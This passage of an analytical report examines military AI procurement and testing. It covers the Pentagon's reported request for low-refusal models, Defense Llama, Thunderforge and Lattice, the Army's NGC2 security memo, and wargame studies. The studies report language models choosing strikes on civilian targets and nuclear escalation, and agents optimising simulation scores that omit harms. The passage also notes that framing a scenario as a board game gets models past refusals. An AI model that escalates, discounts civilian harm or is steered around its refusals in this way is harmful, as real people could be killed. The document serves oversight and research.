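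The document is a version of an update to OpenAI's contract. Among other things, it requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the document does not list the requests that a model should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thought that "minimal refusal rates" probably meant few safeguards or none. It could also mean only that the model should stop refusing lawful work, which is what Tadross wanted.

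OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause was in the contract they signed. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The record is less clear than these statements suggest. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received were labeled as drafts. Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the same update. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Within days, the lawyer said that this version was not final and that the correct one would follow, but gave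 no date. A later version, from February 27, has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the corrected document.

So the public cannot tell whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but OpenAI's denial attributes the wording to the Pentagon. If the denial is accurate, the state asked for fewer refusals and OpenAI refused, which is the opposite of an integrator imposing its preferences on an unwitting customer. If it is inaccurate, OpenAI agreed to the state's request. The request also went directly to a developer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company's own engineers, with security clearances, will help the government, so this change would not have needed a company like Scale.

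By contrast, Anthropic's model for classified networks, Claude Gov, kept its refusals and had separate filters that could block requests, according to the commentator thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. The Pentagon has since insisted on software for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), though a model can still refuse a request that the contract allows. In August 2026 the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil (TechRadar, *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*). Their refusal rates and the instructions behind them do not appear to be public. OpenAI's published limits on its Pentagon work cover domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits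 on Military Artificial Intelligence*), but they would not stop the company from training a model to refuse less.

Scale and the Pentagon therefore probably both chose the change to Defense Llama. Scale decided how to retrain the model, but it did so after watching military users run into refusals, and the Pentagon later sought something similar from OpenAI. Scale was open about the aim, which Tadross described to a reporter. But it made the training examples with its own data system, and it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon can inspect them.

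A customer can also only request changes to behavior it notices. Officers see every refusal, and their complaints reach the supplier and perhaps the next contract, but nobody complains about an alternative the model never mentioned. The Pentagon may sincerely want fewer refusals and still not know what else it lost by getting them. To find out, it could give Llama 3 and Defense Llama the same planning questions, with a serious drawback of the plan hidden in half of the attached documents. It would then count separately how often each model does the task and how often it mentions the drawback. No published test of Defense Llama appears to do this.

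## Anduril's Lattice in Thunderforge and the Army's command network

Retraining can make a model less likely to mention a drawback, as may have happened with Scale's Defense Llama. A planning system can also miss a drawback if the simulation it uses to test plans leaves that drawback out. This could happen in Thunderforge, a prototype that helps large US headquarters write and compare war plans. Scale AI leads the project, and Anduril's command software, Lattice, provides part of the simulation. Lattice is also central to the Army's new battlefield network. In 2025 an Army official complained in writing about how little of that network the Army could see.

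### Entities, tasks and catalogs

Lattice combines reports from radars, cameras, drones and other sensors into one shared picture, and passes orders to machines. The picture consists of entities, which Anduril defines as anything in the world that matters to the user. Examples include the estimated location of a radio transmitter and an aircraft that broadcasts its own position.

Orders are called tasks. According to Anduril, a task can direct an action against the enemy, tell sensors what to look at first, or change how a machine is set up. The recipient can be a robot, a program, a group or a person. Each task has a specification that sets its objective and parameters, as Anduril's *Tasks overview* explains, and the other required fields are a description, a version, and records of who created and last changed the task. Priorities and limits would therefore enter in these places:

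| Setting | Where it goes | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and parameters of one task | The task's specification | The user or program that creates the task |
| Kinds of task a machine can receive | The machine's task catalog | Whoever connects the machine, using definitions worked out with Anduril |
| What sensors should look at first | A task of its own | The user or program that creates the task |
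| Limits on risk | No required field, so probably the specification | The user or program, if the task definition has room for them |

The last row is an inference. Suppose the planner wants a drone to watch the road without flying over the village. If the task definition has a field for areas to avoid, the planner can fill it in. If not, the planner could write the restriction in the description, but the drone's software may never read that text. Lattice may also let the planner mark a restricted zone on the shared map. The data types in Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.1*, a programming kit for Lattice, include "ACM details", which probably refers to airspace control measures such as restricted zones. A zone would help only if the drone's route-planning software takes it into account.

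The catalog limits the options more firmly, much as the list of available actions does in Palantir's Ontology. Anduril says Lattice will not send a machine any task that isn't in its catalog.

Lattice's records would answer some of an investigator's questions. The creator of a task can be a person or an "integration", meaning a program connected to Lattice. If a program created the task, the investigator would need that program's records to find out who wrote its rules. Lattice also marks each finished task as successful or unsuccessful. A drone that circled low over the village could get the same mark as one that kept away, and Lattice's records would show the difference only if the drone's software reported it in a separate field for results.

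Anduril wrote this documentation for outside programmers, and it may omit fields that exist in classified installations. Still, as with Palantir's targeting software, the supplier helps decide which values military users can enter.

### OpenAI's models and drone defence

Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership on December 4, 2024, that would focus initially on anti-drone systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One (2024) that OpenAI's tools would help Lattice's users "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately". In its press release, Anduril (2024) promised "robust oversight" and protocols that emphasise trust and accountability.

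Anduril also planned to train OpenAI's models on its own database of drone threats and defence operations, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with defense contractor Anduril for drone defense systems*. The database would give the integrator some influence over what the model treats as a threat, even if nobody at Anduril set out to use it. Records of defence operations probably contain a much higher share of hostile drones than ordinary airspace does. Suppose that half of the recorded objects were hostile, and that the model learned to give a certain kind of radar track a 90% chance of being hostile. The evidence from the track is then worth odds of nine to one. Over a town where only one object in a hundred is hostile, the correct odds are

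$$9 \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.09$$

which is a chance of about 8%. A model that still reported 90% would lead users to shoot down hobbyists' drones far too readily, although nobody had lowered the weight on civilian harm. Engineers know this problem well and can correct for it, but they need to know how common hostile drones are wherever the system will operate.

Neither Anduril nor OpenAI appears to have published results from their partnership. In November 2025 the Army chose Lattice as its next counter-drone fire-control platform, the software that directs weapons at drones. Lattice had detected, tracked and neutralised drones autonomously in a demonstration at Yuma, according to OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). The OECD text is an AI-generated summary of a news article and doesn't mention OpenAI.

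OpenAI's later drone work seems narrower. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI had partnered with two defense companies competing to build voice-controlled software for drone swarms. Two of the sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have targeting authority.

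Translating a commander's order into a digital instruction can lose part of the order. If a commander says "search the valley but stay away from the village", the instruction needs a field for the second half. Without one, that restriction is lost even if the software interprets the sentence perfectly. Reading the instruction back to the commander before sending it would take a few seconds and catch most such losses.

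### Thunderforge's planning loop

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced Thunderforge on March 5, 2025. Scale AI supplies the agents and Microsoft supplies language models. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) says that Anduril was to build Scale's language-model capability into Lattice's modelling and simulation software. It is not publicly known whether this capability includes Defense Llama. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* reports that DIU did not disclose the contract's value.

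Thunderforge's first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which would use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. Mistakes at this level could do far more harm than a badly chosen strike on a supply road.

Besides speed, DIU's solicitation asked for automated wargames and a comparison of each plan's "advantages, disadvantages and risks", according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). The published requirement doesn't specify which disadvantages and risks the comparison should cover.

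The companies and DIU have described the parts of a loop, which fit together roughly like this:

1. **Draft.** Language models extract details from reports and databases and write a draft plan. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* lists the kind of data that planners need, such as unit readiness, transport timetables, the loads that bridges can carry, and stocks of ammunition.
2. **Critique.** Several agents examine the plan, covering different military domains, and flag weaknesses that human planners may have neglected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.
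3. **Simulate.** A planner asks for a simulation in ordinary language. An agent sends the request to the simulator and summarises the output.
4. **Revise.** Agents change some of the variables and run the simulation again. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that "refine proposed courses of action".

The account of the last two steps comes mostly from Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), which promotes such systems to the Pentagon. One of the first simulators Scale connected was SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA. It models whole theatres faster than real time, from the seafloor to space, including cyber operations and the electromagnetic spectrum. DARPA awarded $49.3 million for the program's fourth phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Radiance Technologies to refine faster-than-real-time simulation and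 modeling for evolving military CONOPS*.

These simulators currently need specialist analysts and can take days to run. Scale says that staffs therefore often drop rigorous modelling first when a crisis begins. If Thunderforge lets ordinary planners run the models in hours, they will test some plans that would otherwise go untested. But specialists also know what a simulator leaves out, and can warn a planner that it assumes an ally's airfields will stay open. An agent could give the same warning if its instructions included the simulator's assumptions.

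The critique step is probably the best place to catch an overlooked harm, but how well it works depends on which critic agents the integrator builds. An agent built to check the naval part of a plan may not assess how a neutral government will react to the plan.

### The simulation score as an objective

According to Scale, running thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations lets planners identify the courses of action "with the highest likelihood of mission success". Taken literally, this means choosing

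$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in L}\ \hat{P}(\text{success} \mid x)$$

where $L$ is the list of plans that the agents have produced and $\hat{P}$ is the share of simulated runs in which plan $x$ succeeds. Agents that revise plans to raise this number are pursuing it as an objective, even if everyone involved thinks of it as a measurement. A cost matters to them only if it changes whether a run counts as a success.

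The definition of success therefore largely determines the result. Suppose the mission is to supply an island, and a run succeeds if at least eight of ten ships arrive within two weeks. A run that loses two ships then counts the same as one that loses none, while losing a third makes it a failure. Civilian ships sunk along the way don't affect the result unless the definition includes them.

Now suppose that plan A succeeds in 82% of runs and plan B in 78%. If success is worth 100, A's lead is worth 4. But plan A also involves striking bases on the adversary's mainland, which adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a much larger war. If that war has a value of −1,000, the added risk lowers A's expected value by 20, and B is better by 16. Plan A would be better if the added risk were below 0.4 percentage points, but a planner cannot determine that from a simulation of ships and missiles.

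The large number of runs causes two more problems, and only one is easy to fix. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 plans, each with a true 60% chance of success, and simulate each plan 100 times. Through luck alone, the best plan will appear to succeed about 76% of the time. Running that plan again with fresh random numbers would reveal the luck, because its score would fall back to around 60%.

Fresh runs don't help with a cost that the simulation never counts. Let $\sigma_S$ be how much the plans' scores vary (their standard deviation), $\sigma_H$ how much their hidden costs vary, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. If both follow normal curves, picking the best-scoring of $n$ plans improves the true value, compared with picking a plan at random, by

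$$z_n(\sigma_S - \rho\,\sigma_H)$$

on average. Here $z_n$ is how far the best of $n$ plans typically stands above the mean, about 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans and 4.4 for 100,000. With $\sigma_S = \sigma_H = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the search pays off, and a bigger search pays off more: the gain rises from about 1.1 to 3.1. If the hidden costs vary four times as much as the scores, the gain becomes a loss of about 0.3 with ten plans and 0.9 with 100,000. The agents would then make matters worse by searching harder.

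Real escalation risks don't follow a normal curve, since most plans probably carry little risk and a few carry a lot. The formula is therefore useful mainly for showing when search makes outcomes worse, which happens when the features that raise a plan's score also raise its hidden harms, and those harms are large. Search can also reduce those harms, even with a crude score, if faster plans happen to be less destructive and $\rho$ is therefore negative.

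Scale's sentence about mission success comes from a promotional paper, so it is weak evidence of how Thunderforge ranks plans. The permutations also include different moves by the adversary, so there could be far fewer distinct plans than permutations. Thunderforge's screen may show losses, time and risks side by side, as DIU's solicitation suggests. Even then, the agents would need a rule for deciding which revisions are improvements.

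### Costs that simulations leave out

SAFE-SiM's list of scores is not public. Scale says the simulation is for assessing likely mission effectiveness and analysing trade-offs in logistics and force structure. Other military simulations give some idea of what it might score. For example, a typical simulation of a warship's defences reports the probability that no missile gets through, the number of missiles fired, total kills and the average distance of a kill. The following table is inferred from examples like this and from what such models need to run.

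| Cost | Usually in the score? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own and enemy losses | Yes | Weapons tests provide the data |
| Time, fuel and munitions | Yes | The simulation has to track them anyway |
| Civilian harm | Sometimes | It needs current data on where people are |
| Escalation | Rarely | No test shows how a government will respond |
| Allied politics | Rarely | Access to bases is usually an assumption made at the start |

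In the supply road example, a score based only on military value, time and munitions gives the heavy strike 9 points, the night strike 6 and jamming 2. The agent would recommend the heavy strike both before and after the adversary's threat.

These omissions are often reasonable. Any estimate of the chance that a government escalates would be largely guesswork, and combining it with a missile's test results in one score could make the whole score less trustworthy. Analysts usually handle such matters outside the model, in discussion or in wargames where people play the adversary. This becomes a problem when agents use the score to revise plans automatically, because people then discuss what the score omits only after the search has finished.

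Political information could also reach Thunderforge through an agent's estimate of whether a threat is genuine. Scale imagines one agent examining political and economic shifts while another runs simulations, and hopes that such systems will help US forces to "distinguish threat from bluff". The estimate would work like a weight. In the supply road example, suppose that retaliation for the night strike costs 4 if the threat is genuine and 1 if it is a bluff, and let $q$ be the chance that it is genuine. With every cost at full weight, the night strike scores $3 - 3q$ and jamming scores 2, so the agent switches to jamming only if $q$ is above one third. A planner who sees the ranking but not the estimate could not tell that the agent had dismissed the threat.

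No single party appears to control the score. DARPA owns SAFE-SiM and had a contractor develop it. Planners presumably decide what counts as success in a given scenario. Scale's agents choose which outputs to fetch and how to summarise them, and Anduril's simulation software may have its own scoring rules. If the score leaves out escalation, the omission may well have begun in a government model that the government's own analysts understood well, and the integrators would then have passed it on to planners who did not understand the model.

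Scale says it tests the data, the underlying models, the software that lets agents work together, and the system for overseeing them. It checks for agents that optimise a reward in unintended ways, which should catch an agent that earns a high score by exploiting a bug in the simulator. An agent that earns a high score without such an exploit would still pass, even if the score leaves out the neutral government.

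War plans are also harder to test than most software. Scale cites a 2020 Pentagon trial of a computer-vision system that watched for intruders at military sites. The testers found that it worked well in daylight and full darkness but poorly at dawn and dusk, and advised commanders to keep more guards on duty at those hours. They could measure its accuracy because they could check whether an intruder was there. If a war never happens, nobody learns how the plan for it would have worked, so the easiest test is whether the plan does well in the simulator, which is what the agents were already trying to achieve.

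### Thunderforge since the contract

Indo-Pacific Command used Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An official there said the command had never before used online AI tools for this kind of exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The project was still at an early stage. Bryce Goodman, who led it as a contractor at DIU, told IEEE Spectrum that a language model might present a plan that sounds convincing but sends a warship through Australia.

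According to Scale, testing was under way at both commands by January 2026. Plans that update themselves from live sensor data were still only a hope. No later account of Thunderforge's performance or decision to adopt it permanently appears to be public.

Dan Tadross of Scale told IEEE Spectrum that planners would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they apply strategic judgement to the options the agents generate. Scale expects that escalatory actions, individual targeting and fighting in cities will still need a direct human decision. It also recommends that the Pentagon test planning staffs that use agents against staffs that don't. That would be a good experiment if the judges scored the plans for diplomatic and civilian costs as well as for speed and success. A panel of retired diplomats and officers could score the plans without knowing which staff wrote each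 one.

### The Army's September 2025 memo

The second programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is further along. It connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. In July 2025 the Army awarded a prototype contract for it to a team led by Anduril, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The contract was worth about $100 million, and the partners included Palantir and Microsoft. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the aim for AI in this work as "human decisions at machine speed".

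Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test within eight weeks. On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo about the result. Breaking Defense reported on the memo at the start of October, and Reuters followed two days later with an article that appears as BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Chiulli was also the official responsible for authorising the prototype, and made several specific findings:

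- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need.
- The system did not log what users did, so the Army could not trace misuse of classified information.
- The platform hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through an Army security assessment.
- One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

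Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting access that the Army could not detect, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". In the memo, Chiulli also blamed the way the Army and its contractors were working. There seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, Chiulli wrote, according to Pomerleau's article *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

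Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that its team had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. That statement and the memo could both be true, since the numbers above concern individual applications and Chiulli was judging the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army sort and fix its vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) also reports that the Army had worked with the developer on the fixes.

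These replies are plausible. An early prototype is expected to have flaws, and an authorising official who records them is doing the job properly. But the Army had given soldiers the flawed version, and the public learned of the problem only because someone leaked the memo.

### Repairs and new contracts

In December 2025, Congress's draft defense bill would have withheld half of the programme's development money until the Army Secretary reported on its funding plans, according to The Washington Times (2025).

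On June 22, 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for the whole Next Gen C2 programme. The layer combines Anduril's Lattice with Palantir's Foundry and software from Raft. The order falls under an agreement that lets the Army buy up to $20 billion of Anduril's products over ten years, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). That agreement covers many kinds of purchase, and the Army gave no price for the data layer. Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival design with the 25th Infantry Division, will now use Anduril's data layer there.

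By July, NGC2 included more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. About 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tried it in the Mojave Desert that month. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials described a very different approach to security. Every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the operational environment, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it. The Army also rejects vendors that can't meet its security requirements.

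The Army gave these descriptions to reporters it had invited, and no independent assessment of the fixes appears to be public. Officials did not say whether the system now logs every user's actions or limits each user to what their clearance allows, the subjects of the memo's most basic complaints.

Soldiers also found that hardware overheated, connections dropped, and some applications did not show all the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). The Army still plans to send core parts of NGC2 to more units, starting with a corps focused on the Pacific. It has requested about $4 billion for the coming year.

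### Security logs and an agent's objectives

Chiulli's memo was about security, specifically who could open a file, what users did and whether the code was safe. None of its reported findings concerns what an AI agent in NGC2 tries to achieve or how it weighs outcomes, so they are not evidence that Anduril hid an objective from the Army.

The Army could fix every flaw on Chiulli's list and still not know how an application ranks plans. A complete log would record that a planner opened a report about refugees in the village, but not whether the software that ranked the strikes had counted the refugees. Code scans look for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, so they would not detect that a program gives civilian harm a quarter of its proper weight.

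Security work can still make objectives easier to examine. An investigator cannot rerun a recommendation without logs showing which data the agent had, which version of each program was running, and what the user asked for. The memo shows that the Army lacked these logs in September 2025.

Continuous updates make the check harder. If each of 40 applications is updated once a month, on a random day, the chance that none of them changes on a given day is $(29/30)^{40}$, or about 26%. Over a week it is practically zero. A test of how NGC2 ranks plans would soon describe a version that no longer exists, unless the Army keeps old versions or repeats the test automatically after each update. The Army already scans for vulnerabilities continuously, so it could run a fixed set of planning problems on the same schedule.

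The Army has a formal channel for influencing objectives. Anduril and Lockheed must work with their Army divisions to tailor "applications, algorithms and hardware" to commanders' priorities, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). If a commander asked for faster fire missions, an engineer would have to decide what the software should give up for speed. It is not public whether anyone records that decision or shows it to the next commander who inherits the software.

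Some security measures could also remove information about civilians without users noticing. Stricter permissions could keep the refugee report from an agent, as they could on Palantir's platform, and so could automatic quarantine. If monitoring tools cut off the application that marks where civilians are, the map may simply look emptier. The Army has not said what the quarantined application did, or whether the soldiers using the system that day got a message that it was gone.

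## Crisis simulations that vary the model and the framing

Researchers can run simulated wars with commercial models and vary the model, the prompt or the list of permitted actions. Outsiders can't rerun a ranking from the Army's new network or Maven with one setting changed. But an integrator makes the same choices as the researchers when it builds a planning tool, so these experiments give some idea of how much each choice matters.

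In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as leaders of invented countries, a set-up that later researchers copied. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now obsolete. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

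### Changing the model

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted this design to study which targets models choose. In each simulation, the same model runs all six fictional countries, and the first event is a surprise attack by Oceana on its neighbour Eastland. On each of 14 days, every country picks up to three actions from a list of 30, and then a further agent, the "world model", summarises the consequences for everyone. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all three.

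The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps:

$$\text{CTR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} C_r$$

$R$ is the number of simulations and $C_r$ is the number of such strikes in simulation $r$. Drinkall also reports a breach rate, the share of simulations with at least one such strike.

The simulated casualty value is a fixed number of deaths for each kind of target, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall based each value on three real attacks from the past decade, choosing the deadliest that clearly fitted, so the values are high. A model's mean casualty value is the average over its strikes on civilian and "dual-use" targets, excluding strikes on military targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians.

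| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | 16.7% | about 33% | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

Llama chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini, which is the only statistically reliable difference in the second row. GPT-4o's true rate might be close to either model's. Civilian strikes were also rare, and Llama's equaled about 1.4% of the 252 actions that the six countries could take in total in each simulation.

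The mean casualty value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which Drinkall describes as growing tolerance for harm. The frequency of civilian strikes supports this reading. In an average early turn, 2.5% of simulations included a civilian strike, compared with 25.3% in an average late turn. These frequencies are more reliable than the mean, which can rise even when fewer people die. For example, a country that bombs nine bridges and a hospital scores 25.5, but it would score 210 if it bombed only the hospital. The mean also depends on the casualty value of each target, and the main text and the appendix give different values for the same civilian targets.

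### What Drinkall's agents knew about costs

The system prompt reproduced in Drinkall's appendix instructs each agent to treat its decisions "as if they carry real world consequences for human lives and infrastructure". The list of actions describes the harm from each civilian strike in words, such as "extensive civilian harm" for a strike on a refugee camp. The agents sometimes chose these strikes even though the prompts described the harm to civilians.

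The prompts nevertheless made civilian harm easy to underweight:

- The agents never saw the casualty values that Drinkall used to score them.
- The prompts do not mention the laws of war or any rules of engagement.
- The daily briefing lists changes in each country's resources separately, but reports civilian deaths only if the world model mentions them. Its instructions ask for effects "such as diplomatic shifts, operational capacity, and public sentiment". A summary could follow them and leave out the people killed in a hospital.
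- Each agent had to explain its choices in under 30 words.
- Oceana's profile describes it as ready to absorb an international backlash and convinced that military dominance is the clearest path to security.

Half of the 30 actions were strikes, five of them on civilian targets, and Drinkall acknowledges that this mix may have encouraged aggression. Because no sensible integrator would put "refugee camp" on a list of targets, the experiment is poor evidence that a real product would recommend bombing one, but it suggests that some models need an explicit limit on civilian harm.

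Drinkall concludes that the choice of model is the primary predictor of legal and moral risk in targeting. But the experiment varied only one other thing, a sentence placing the war in the South China Sea, the Middle East or Eastern Europe. Region had no reliable effect on civilian strikes, though Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations per model and region, the experiment could easily miss a sizeable effect. It also does not compare the choice of model with the settings listed above, because every agent had the same prompts.

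### Changing the options and the country

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, built a test with Scale AI that shows more about the effect of the options a model is offered. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 short scenarios about force, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offers two or three responses and has slots for country names. Filling the slots with different countries produced 66,473 questions.

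In some scenarios about the use of force, the models could choose only between using force and not using it, while others added a threat or show of force as a middle option. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models when it had two options, but mostly chose the middle one when it had three. In the scenarios about intervention, all seven models chose a large intervention less often when a smaller one was available. An integrator whose planning tool offers only "strike" and "do nothing" may therefore get a strike from a model that would have recommended a warning if it had that option.

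The country named in the prompt also affected the recommendations. When given two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain. No model recommended force that often for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios that all five countries shared. A military product's prompt would probably name the customer, and this could make the product's recommendations more aggressive.

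Model size also made a difference. Llama 3.1 8B chose force at a 26% higher rate than the 70B version, which could matter to an integrator that needs a model small enough to run in a vehicle.

Four of the seven authors worked at Scale, and Scale's team of postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote and reviewed the scenarios. The paper warns governments against using off-the-shelf models before testing and fine-tuning them, and Scale sells both services. The advice may still be right, since CSIS researchers co-wrote the paper and other experiments also show large differences between models. But outsiders cannot check the scenarios for slant, because Jensen and colleagues withheld the full dataset to keep it out of future models' training data.

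Defense Llama is not among the seven models, although Scale had announced it a month before the paper's tests of commercial models in December 2024. Testing it alongside Llama 3 would have shown whether the retraining made the model more willing to recommend force.

### Deadlines

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. Nine of the 21 games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side ahead in territory at the deadline won if neither side had won earlier.

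GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning) in games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but two of six with a deadline. If Payne had tested only open-ended games, GPT-5.2 would have looked like the cautious choice.

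Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the text. The wording differs greatly. In one deadline scenario, the leader is told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the leader is told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. The best comparison is probably a race for mineral deposits, which has a deadline but no such language. GPT-5.2 played it twice and peaked between 450 (a limited nuclear strike) and 725 (a campaign of several strikes). It never went above 450 in open-ended games. That suggests the deadline had some effect of its own, but two games are very few, and this scenario also had a winner-takes-all rule.

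*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives better evidence, from 320 games with four models. In the baseline, 65% of games ended in war. When the agents learned that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, so the models no longer differed. For one model, knowing the end date mattered far more than the number of rivals. It went to war in 100% of games with a known end and in 30% of games with additional players.

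The models may have been responding sensibly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such situations, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is high enough:

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

Here $\delta$ is that chance, $R$ is what each side gets when both cooperate, $P$ is what each gets when both cheat, and $T$ is what one side gets by cheating a partner who cooperates. In a known final round $\delta$ is zero, so each side does better by cheating. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

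A military deadline is rarely the final round of a conflict. The planner in the invented example wanted the supply road closed by Friday, but the enemy can still retaliate on Saturday. A model that treats Friday as the final round could discount that retaliation even though it has the data. Nobody appears to have tested this with a planning tool. Something similar may have contributed to the late rise in civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations, since each day's prompt included how many of the 14 days had passed.

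### Changing the prompt by accident

*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a war game in which one model plays another. Its designers wanted the system prompt to give rules without strategic advice, but the opening sentence named nuclear and military victory as the two ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to "force a draw". They acknowledge that this plausibly skewed the results. An engineer who lists strikes first in a military prompt could also skew a model's output without noticing.

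*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a design that makes such effects easier to trace. Each system prompt combines a description of the context, an experimental treatment, the payoffs of a game and a shared ending. Six contexts, four games and two treatments give 48 prompts, and researchers can replace one part while keeping the rest. Even the context labelled "neutral" sets an objective, because it includes an instruction to collect as many points as possible and the statement "Score is the only metric". An agent that follows this instruction ignores any harm that does not lower its score.

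Framing can also affect whether a model answers at all. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons and must choose the last move after nine scripted rounds of escalation. The paper presents this decision as a move in a board game, which allowed all nine models to engage with it. An integrator could use similar wording to get around a refusal without retraining the model. But a model that treats the scenario as a game may also weigh deaths differently, so its answers may not carry over to real planning.

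*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that models' decisions in a crisis changed both when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they reran it unchanged. The benchmark therefore repeats each question, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

### Whether threats work on simulated agents

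Payne's games provide the most direct evidence on deterrence. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from warnings to strikes, and after 18% of actions at the threshold of tactical nuclear use. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the threatening side had already shown it would follow through.

These figures would weaken the case for relying on threats. Under the test in the worked example, a threat that works 25% of the time is worth making only if success would spare the adversary a loss more than three times as large as the loss from retaliating. At 18%, the loss avoided has to be more than four and a half times as large.

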